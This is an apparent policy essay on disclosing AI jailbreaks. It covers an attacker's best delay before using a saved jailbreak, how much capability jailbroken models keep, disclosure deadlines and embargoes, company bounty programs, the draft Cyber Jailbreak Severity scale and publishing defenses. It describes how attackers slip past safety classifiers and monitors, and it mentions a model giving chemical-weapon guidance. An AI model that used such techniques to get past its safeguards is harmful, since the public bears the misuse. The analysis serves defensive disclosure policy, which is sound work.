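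Criminals with a jailbreak face rising stakes, because the models keep improving. To cover their case, one can add stealth to the essay's formula. Suppose the attacker, after starting, uses the jailbreak steadily until it stops working, and that its half-life in use is h_u instead of h. Adding up the expected gains from every month of use gives a new best delay:

Δ* = max(0, (h − h_u) / ln 2 − τ)

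The essay's result is the special case in which the first use ends the jailbreak, so that h_u is zero. If use doesn't shorten the jailbreak's life, the attacker should start today. Attackers who hide their activity well therefore have the least reason to wait. With τ at 4.3 months, waiting is worthwhile only if use would cut the half-life by more than about 3 months. A jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months unused and 6 months in use is worth saving for 4.4 months, compared with 13 months if the first use ended it.

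### What observed attacks leave out

The essay concludes that if attackers do save their best jailbreaks, developers see only what someone was willing to reveal and may overestimate their safeguards. Axelrod and Iliev had similarly warned countries not to judge their vulnerability to cyberattacks by what they see when the stakes are low. The essay adds that some people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks haven't bothered, because current models are still too weak to be useful to them.

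The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but names no such group. The extended formula is also consistent with another explanation for the lack of observed attacks: skilled attackers may be using their jailbreaks now without getting caught. Developers would underestimate the threat in either case, but better monitoring could expose only the jailbreaks already in use.

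How much developers underestimate the threat also depends on where they get their information. Paid testers have no reason to save an attack for a later model, and AISI's testers have broken every model they reported on, so a developer that takes those results seriously already knows that strong jailbreaks exist. A developer that sees few attacks in its own traffic and concludes that its filters work is more likely to be surprised.

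A burst of strong new attacks soon after a major release would be only weak evidence for the essay's account, because testers and hobbyists also concentrate on new models. The evidence would be stronger if several of those attacks also worked on year-old snapshots and nobody had reported them in the meantime.

### How much a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak is worth less if it makes the model worse at the task. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss with five multiple-choice tests, mostly of biology, and used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Averaging their results over the five tests gives these figures:

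| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 92% |

From Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by 37% for an honest user and by 87% for someone using a jailbreak. The jailbreak user gained more mainly because stronger models are better at decoding the ciphers that most of these jailbreaks use. An attacker who expects this to continue has another reason to wait, which the timing formula leaves out. But this extra incentive is probably small now. Haiku is a small, cheap model, and an attacker can already choose a larger one. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the share of accuracy kept under a jailbreak rose by only four percentage points, and it can't rise much further.

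The loss is greater on harder work. On a DNA-cloning planning test, Opus 4.6 scored 97% without a jailbreak and 73% with one. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent, searching the web and delegating parts of the job to other agents. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40%. Some of that loss may come from the setup, since the team had to adapt jailbreaks meant for single questions, and the agents told to work in cipher often slipped back into plain text, which a monitor could have read. If the loss is real, a jailbreak's value for long tasks, the kind METR's 4.3-month doubling time describes, is well below what the model's ordinary abilities suggest.

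Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so their average accuracy loss is a poor guide to the loss from those that do. Some elaborate ciphers got 52% to 92% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique, got 92% to 100% past them and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. That advice seems right, at least for question answering, because the best attackers can avoid almost all of the loss.

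### A planner who sets a deadline

A finder who wants to protect people has to decide how long to give the developer before publishing. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this choice for software. A planner acting in the public interest, such as the CERT Coordination Center, sets a protected period after which it will publish the flaw, and the vendor, knowing the deadline, decides when to release a patch. Writing a patch faster costs more. While the flaw is secret, users suffer some losses from attackers who found it independently, and they lose much more if it becomes public before a patch exists. The vendor bears only part of those losses, so without a deadline it typically patches later than is best for society.

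An invented example shows why the best disclosure deadline usually lies between immediate disclosure and none. Suppose a patch that takes t months costs the vendor $16 million divided by t. Users lose $1 million a month while the flaw is secret and $10 million a month once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses and picks the patch date that minimizes its own total cost.

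| Policy | Patch arrives after | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 2.5 months | $6.3 million | $25.3 million | $31.6 million |
| Four-month deadline | 4 months | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Never publish | 8 months | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |

Publishing a flaw immediately pushes the vendor to patch it faster but exposes users until the patch arrives, while keeping it secret gives the vendor no reason to hurry. Under the four-month deadline, the vendor finishes the patch just in time, so users avoid the heavy losses that come when an unpatched flaw is public. If more attackers found the flaw on their own, doubling the losses while it was still secret, the best deadline would shorten to 2.8 months.

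A deadline can do harm if the developer would rather miss it. The developer of a chatbot may bear very little of the damage from a jailbreak, because the victims often have no connection to the company. If the vendor in the example bore only 5% of the losses, it would take 5.7 months to release a fix, even under threat of publication. A four-month deadline would then cost $23.4 million in total, compared with $18.8 million under secrecy. The planner's best deadline would be 5.7 months, the shortest that the vendor would meet. Arora and colleagues wrote about flaws that a vendor knows how to fix. If a jailbreak exploits a weakness that nobody can remove, there might be no deadline that the developer could meet.

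Another economic model, *Network Security*, also counts the harm that disclosure does to users who don't install the update.

### Why software may be the wrong guide

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against adopting the disclosure habits of software security. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Researchers who published similar models in full argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed something to study. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments often hold for software flaws but that nobody had shown they hold for AI.

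In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, publishing a finding helps attackers less if they would have discovered it themselves, would have learned of it from one another, or can't understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Code that anyone can run extends the zone to people with almost no skill. Research on defenses can help attackers too, since the design of a detector may reveal how to evade it.

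Defenders gain most from a publication if they didn't already know about the problem, if it gets more people working on a solution, and if a good solution exists and spreads easily. Software flaws usually have such a solution, because a patch often takes only weeks to write and many programs install it automatically. Locks can be much harder to fix. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is more like the lock case, because it exploits social habits. For example, thieves who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Setting aside the other benefits of open science, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would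 reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between. Blocking a known prompt on a hosted model is easier than updating most software. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a superficial change can remove a weakness or the weakness is part of the system's foundations, and many jailbreaks seem to exploit weaknesses of the second kind. AI agents have since moved both ends of the Goldilocks zone, because less skilled people can now apply a paper and more people could have found the attack without it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

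Researchers often justify publishing an attack by saying that someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision and have researchers ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a conference or a funder, which can set a rule for hundreds of papers. It is less persuasive for a single author with good reason to expect a rival's paper next month, since withholding would delay the harm by only a month.

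### Publishing, embargo and silence compared

A second invented example combines these considerations. A researcher finds a jailbreak that works on several hosted models and on downloaded copies of open-weight ones. The unit of harm is the attacker-month, which is one attacker having a working jailbreak for one month, and the total covers H = 24 months.

- Publication would give the jailbreak to N = 100 attackers, including anyone who would otherwise have found it alone.
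- A share u = 5% of their use is on copies that nobody can patch.
- While the jailbreak is secret, r = 1 new attacker a month finds it and tells nobody.
- Developers patch hosted models p = 1 month after publication, or by the end of an embargo of e = 3 months.
- If the researcher tells nobody, no developer patches it within the 24 months.

The harm under each policy is then

publish now: N × [(1 − u)p + uH]

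embargo: re²/2 + uN(H − e)

silence: rH²/2

The squared terms appear because the number of secret finders and the average time they have held the jailbreak both grow with e. After e months, there are re secret finders, who have held the jailbreak for e/2 months on average. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Publish now | Embargo | Silence | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
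| None | 215 | 110 | 288 | Embargo |
| One new secret finder every five months | 215 | 106 | 58 | Silence |
| 500 added attackers | 1,075 | 530 | 288 | Silence |
| 20% of use on unpatchable copies | 560 | 425 | 288 | Silence |
| Embargo and patch take 12 months | 215 | 132 | 288 | Embargo |
| Patch takes 3 months after publication | 405 | 110 | 288 | Embargo |

Time to patch hardly affects the choice between an embargo and silence. An embargo does less harm than silence when

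r × (H + e)/2 > u × N

With the original numbers, the left side is 13.5 and the right side is 5, so the ranking reverses if rediscovery becomes 2.7 times slower, or if either the number of added attackers or the unpatchable share becomes 2.7 times larger. Rediscovery is probably the most uncertain of the three, since the measured rates come from software and predate AI models that can search for flaws. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, reaches a similar conclusion that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply.

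Immediate publication is the best option only if private reports achieve very little. With the other numbers unchanged, the embargo would have to last almost 20 months before immediate publication did less harm. Developers would also have to respond to publicity within a month, but the Ben-Gurion jailbreak still worked on many chatbots after several months online.

The example overstates the harm from silence, because developers often stop an old jailbreak by accident when they harden or replace a model. If that happened here after 12 months, silence would lead to about 83 attacker-months, fewer than the embargo. The example also overstates the harm from publication, since people who can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it gain little from a published prompt. Open copies may also be less capable than the best hosted models. If a month of misuse on an open copy did a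 fifth as much harm as a month on a hosted model, the embargo's total would fall from 110 to about 25, while the total for silence would fall only from 288 to 276.

The researcher could also report the jailbreak privately and never publish it. If developers still patched within three months, this would allow only 19 attacker-months of misuse, far less than any policy in the table. With these numbers, the embargo leads to less misuse only if developers would take more than 14 months to patch without the prospect of publication. The example covers only misuse, so it leaves out what other researchers learn from a published attack and any defenses they build with it.

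## Publication, embargo or silence: rules and positions

Someone who finds a jailbreak might earn $50,000 or get no reply, depending on which company's model it breaks and what kind of harm it enables. Researchers and companies also disagree about whether finders should publish jailbreaks, withhold them until there is a fix, or never release them.

### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

OpenAI (2026) runs a private program that pays for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards, and in July it doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). To win the April version (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026), a participant needed one prompt that drew answers to five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so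 it presumably stopped winners from reporting even how long a fix took.

OpenAI has no regular bounty program for most other jailbreaks of its models. The public bounty for safety problems that it opened in March excludes jailbreaks, though it occasionally runs private campaigns for them (OpenAI, 2026). The public program accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. That threshold is high for an attack that someone can repeat. If an injection works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix, but many jailbreaks exploit weaknesses without one.

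Anthropic's rules depend on the type of harm. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it has a private bounty program, which paid up to $25,000 in 2025 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the program's terms, which bar participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent.

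After the US government's intervention that June, Anthropic opened a much freer program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing, even though Anthropic itself has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell their jailbreaks on a black market.

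Anthropic's general bug bounty policy from May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. It protects good-faith researchers from legal action and supports their right to publish. However, Anthropic asks them to disclose nothing until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Because jailbreaks are outside the program, it is unclear whether the legal protection covers someone who emails one. This uncertainty could deter people from reporting, since testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's rules of use.

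Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programs. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. xAI lists a separate email address for model safety. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but got only an automated reply. Later Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better, though the company hasn't confirmed that it acted on the report.

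Someone who finds a jailbreak can also sell it to an outside buyer. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails. That is at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's top reward, but 0DIN doesn't require the jailbreak to be universal.

Anthropic and xAI list addresses where a researcher outside the bounty programs can report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass harm, but the researcher has no assurance that anyone will fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that such a researcher has nowhere safe to report the jailbreak, which is slightly too strong given those addresses.

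### Whether a jailbreak is a reportable flaw

Google has explained why it treats jailbreaks differently from security flaws. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) argues that the feedback buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's staff need to diagnose a problem and retrain the model. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company says it doesn't consider a reward program "the right format" for problems with a model's content. Google has also said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

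A good argument for this is that reward programs work best when each report describes a distinct flaw that engineers can fix. Jailbreaks are easy to multiply, as the cheap AI-built versions of He and Li's attack showed, so a company that paid for every working prompt could buy thousands of variants without becoming safer.

A company can pay for jailbreak techniques instead of individual prompts. Anthropic's general program already awards a single bounty when several flaws have the same underlying cause, and a jailbreak program could adopt that rule. Its submission form could include fields for the model version and context.

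Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting channels. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgment and had no way to describe the jailbreak. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on a report. Both channels deal with one answer at a time, so neither suits someone reporting a method that works on hundreds of requests.

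They also dispute that fixes need long-term work, since some filters can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The research on rapid patching supports them for known techniques, but the filters were not tested against attackers who knew how they worked. Google is probably right that removing the underlying weaknesses will take years, but that is a poor reason to refuse reports of techniques, which a developer may be able to block in days.

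*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that Google should probably pay for jailbreaks that extract dangerous information, even if it ignores the rest. This compromise would exclude the many prompts that only make a chatbot swear.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

To separate dangerous jailbreaks from trivial ones, a developer needs a scale, and most developers keep theirs private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company also has reason to grade its own jailbreaks leniently, because it would like to advertise that its models withstood outside testing. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

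| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | A single software flaw | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does a working attack take once the attacker knows the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
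| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The assessor can raise the final level, for example when there is no quick fix, but can't lower it.

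On this scale, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline may have been trivial. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added little or no capability. But Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the severity as still contested.

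A jailbreak's severity can also fall even if it still works as well as ever. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. Attack success rates don't measure this kind of decline. An old jailbreak of an old model may matter little because attackers can get the same help from a newer model without a jailbreak.

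Publication has the opposite effect. If C, B, W and D are the scores for the four criteria in the table, then

total = C + B + W + D

Suppose a trusted researcher has kept a jailbreak confidential, so D is zero. Publishing it raises D to its maximum and leaves the other three scores the same. Whether the jailbreak moves up a level depends on how close the total already was to the next threshold.

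Scoring public jailbreaks as more severe makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it gives researchers a reason to publish. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity score, so a researcher whose private report gets little attention can raise its priority by making it public. A confidential jailbreak may also score too low, since neither the researcher nor the company knows whether criminals have already found it. The draft leaves unclear how to score a technique that is easy to find but that the person who reported it has kept private. Such a technique seems to qualify for both the lowest and the highest score.

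Scoring discoverability separately would solve part of the problem, because a company could then rank private reports by the harm they would do if leaked. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft with established systems for scoring software flaws. The best known, CVSS, leaves the availability of exploit code out of its base score and accounts for it separately.

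### The case for full publication

Supporters of full publication argue that it pressures developers to fix a jailbreak, prevents them from hiding it, lets other researchers test defenses against it, and warns the people who rely on the model. It also informs every developer at once, which is useful because attacks often work on several companies' models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that optimized strings could transfer from one model to another.

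Publication does harm mainly by helping people who can copy a jailbreak but couldn't have found one, and there seem to be many of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Publicity also doesn't reliably lead to a fix, since many chatbots were still vulnerable to the Ben-Gurion jailbreak after seven months. In software, the clearest gains came from threatening to publish after a deadline, which gave vendors time to write a patch first.

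Most of the benefits of reporting a jailbreak publicly don't require publishing the prompt. A business deciding whether to use a model needs to know that someone has broken it, how badly, and whether the developer has responded. The developer needs the prompt but can receive it privately. The only others who need it are researchers testing other defenses, and the finder can share it with them directly. This excludes unknown researchers, who have done some of the best work in this field, but it keeps the prompt from everyone else.

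According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers post their findings on X because the alternative is signing an NDA with no end date. Stricter secrecy rules can therefore lead to more published jailbreaks if enough people refuse to sign.

### Embargoes and an independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose replacing these arrangements with a clearinghouse, an independent organization that would take reports year-round. It would check who was submitting them, grade them on a shared scale with help from outside experts, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited period to respond, after which the finder could publish and collect a bounty from a fund the developers had paid into.

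A clearinghouse would be most useful for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because a single report would reach all the companies. At present, the NDAs in bounty programs don't make clear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn the others.

The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process. The center delivered a report on the Inception jailbreak to the major developers, but the finder later said that the same prompts still worked on Claude. FLARE-AI may get more reports delivered, but somebody still has to make companies fix the jailbreaks and check that they have.

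A clearinghouse could set a deadline for developers to fix each jailbreak and then retest it. If developers couldn't fix it, the clearinghouse would have to choose between publishing a working attack and extending the embargo indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for a reasonable time to fix but don't propose a length or explain what should happen when it runs out. The clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, and a thief who copied it could release them all at once.

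Developers may have a legal reason not to join a clearinghouse voluntarily. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. A clearinghouse's outside record would make it harder for a company to ignore a report and later deny having known about it, which is a good reason for governments to want a clearinghouse.

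Both authors could benefit from a better-funded reporting system, because Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks. Still, OpenAI's own page confirms their main complaint about its NDA.

They also propose changes that companies could make immediately. An NDA could cover prompts and harmful answers but let finders report the jailbreak to governments and other affected developers and, after a fix, describe their work in general terms. Some details should probably stay secret after the fix, because an attacker can often make a blocked prompt work again by rewording it. But that doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed or when it stopped working.

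### Withholding the attack

The industry consortium MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model on its jailbreak benchmark but withholds the prompts, the code, the names of the attacks and each model's results for particular kinds of harm. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm that could follow, rather than the typical harm. They also wanted to stop developers from training on the test.

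Maple and colleagues' publication policy depends on who could use the information. For weapons of mass harm, they expect to keep publishing only results pooled across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, they intend to publish each model's results eventually, because experts told them that organizations responding to such abuse would find the figures valuable. They are waiting until they can give margins of error, which seems wise because the benchmark's judge often mislabels answers.

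All eight models in the benchmark were open-weight, so publishing the attacks could not have led to patches for existing copies. That removes one of the main reasons to publish, though withholding the attacks mostly stops people who lack the skill to retrain a model.

Withholding the details means outsiders have to take many of the results on trust. MLCommons reserves the full evidence for authorized auditors and researchers, and one of its member organizations has reviewed the attack code. A review by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing. The policy also means a chemical company choosing between two of the models can't find out which is more likely to help someone build a weapon.

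Some finders keep their jailbreaks secret for fear that governments will start banning models. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny, who often publishes working prompts, reportedly held back what was said to be a universal jailbreak for this reason. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the claim was true. The fear was understandable, since Fable 5 had been taken offline a month earlier over a much narrower jailbreak. But a ban was not inevitable. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research, reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had been publicly released even though the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks for it within hours.

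Keeping quiet for this reason protects people's access to the model but does nothing for the victims of misuse. If the finder doesn't tell the developer either, the jailbreak may keep working until someone else finds it. That might not take long, since Barton-Cooper and Pliny independently arrived at similar jailbreaks in late 2025. A government that responds to reports by withdrawing models also gives finders and developers a shared reason to hide jailbreaks. A severity scale that officials trusted might help, since they could ignore a trivial jailbreak without appearing careless.

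### Publishing or hiding a defense

Publishing a defense is less dangerous than publishing a jailbreak, because anyone can copy a prompt, but an attacker who reads about a defense still has to work out how to beat it. Attackers can also learn a lot about a defense without reading about it, as the human competitors in *The Attacker Moves Second* did. Secrecy did give one defense, MELON, some extra protection.

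The benefit of publishing a defense is that other people can discover that it doesn't work. If the designers of the defenses in that study had kept the details private, outsiders might never have shown how misleading the original results were, and companies might have relied on those results. There is little reason to hide the details of a defense that no product uses yet.

A company with a defense already in use has more to lose, but it can let outsiders attack the system without revealing how it works. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an open contest in which 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a model protected by Anthropic's classifiers. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000. In a later program, Anthropic had researchers attack classifiers it had not yet deployed,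 so it could fix any flaws before criminals found them.

When a company keeps a defense's design secret and holds a contest to break it, the contest tests the defense only against people who don't know the design, so the results can't show how well it would resist a former employee or anyone else who does. If participants sign an NDA, the public also learns about failures only when the company chooses to announce them. Hiding a defense's design is therefore easier to justify when independent testers can study it and publish their conclusions.

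Companies can publish some details at little risk. Anthropic has listed which cyber requests Fable 5's classifiers should block, which they should allow, and which harmless ones they may block to be safe. Attackers could learn much of this by trial and error, while honest programmers need to know it. So do people reporting jailbreaks, who otherwise can't tell whether an answer got past the safeguards or the developer meant to allow it.

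MLCommons published its automated judge's scoring rules and measured error rates but withheld the judge's prompts and decision thresholds. A developer could do the same for a safety classifier, which would let outsiders learn how often it fails without showing attackers exactly how close to the threshold they could go.

### What companies don't publish

No major developer publishes how long it takes to fix reported jailbreaks. In its general bounty program, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but gives no date for a fix. It is stricter with others, setting disclosure deadlines for the flaws it finds in their software. Jailbreaks are harder to fix than software flaws, so the same deadlines might be unreasonable, but Anthropic could still report how long its fixes take.

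Companies probably already have data on rediscovery, which matters greatly when choosing between an embargo and silence. Anthropic's general program pays only the first person to report a flaw, so its staff have to identify duplicates. If jailbreak programs keep similar records, a company could count how often a second person reports the same technique within 30, 60 or 90 days. The count would miss rediscoveries by criminals, who don't send reports, and might be too high for techniques that few people are looking for. It would still be better than using the rediscovery rate for browser flaws.

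The public also doesn't know how many jailbreaks companies receive, how many they reject or how severe they judge them to be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to exchange safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't tell how often they use the agreement to share jailbreaks. General safety ratings don't provide this information either. The Future of Life Institute gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment in the summer of 2026, despite large differences in how they handle jailbreak reports.

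Companies could publish all these figures without revealing a single prompt. They could also manipulate the figures by closing reports early, which would shorten the average time to fix. If a company blocked the exact wording of 100 reported jailbreaks within five days, it could truthfully report an average of five days or less, even if 60 of them worked again after a light rewording. A useful record would include the date of each report, the date of the fix, and the result of a later test with reworded prompts.

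A third party could keep part of this record even if companies refused to cooperate. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions, which let researchers prove they found something first without publishing it. Whoever finds a jailbreak could give an independent organization a sealed, dated copy on the day they report it to the developer. The organization could then rerun it every month and publish only the date it stopped working.
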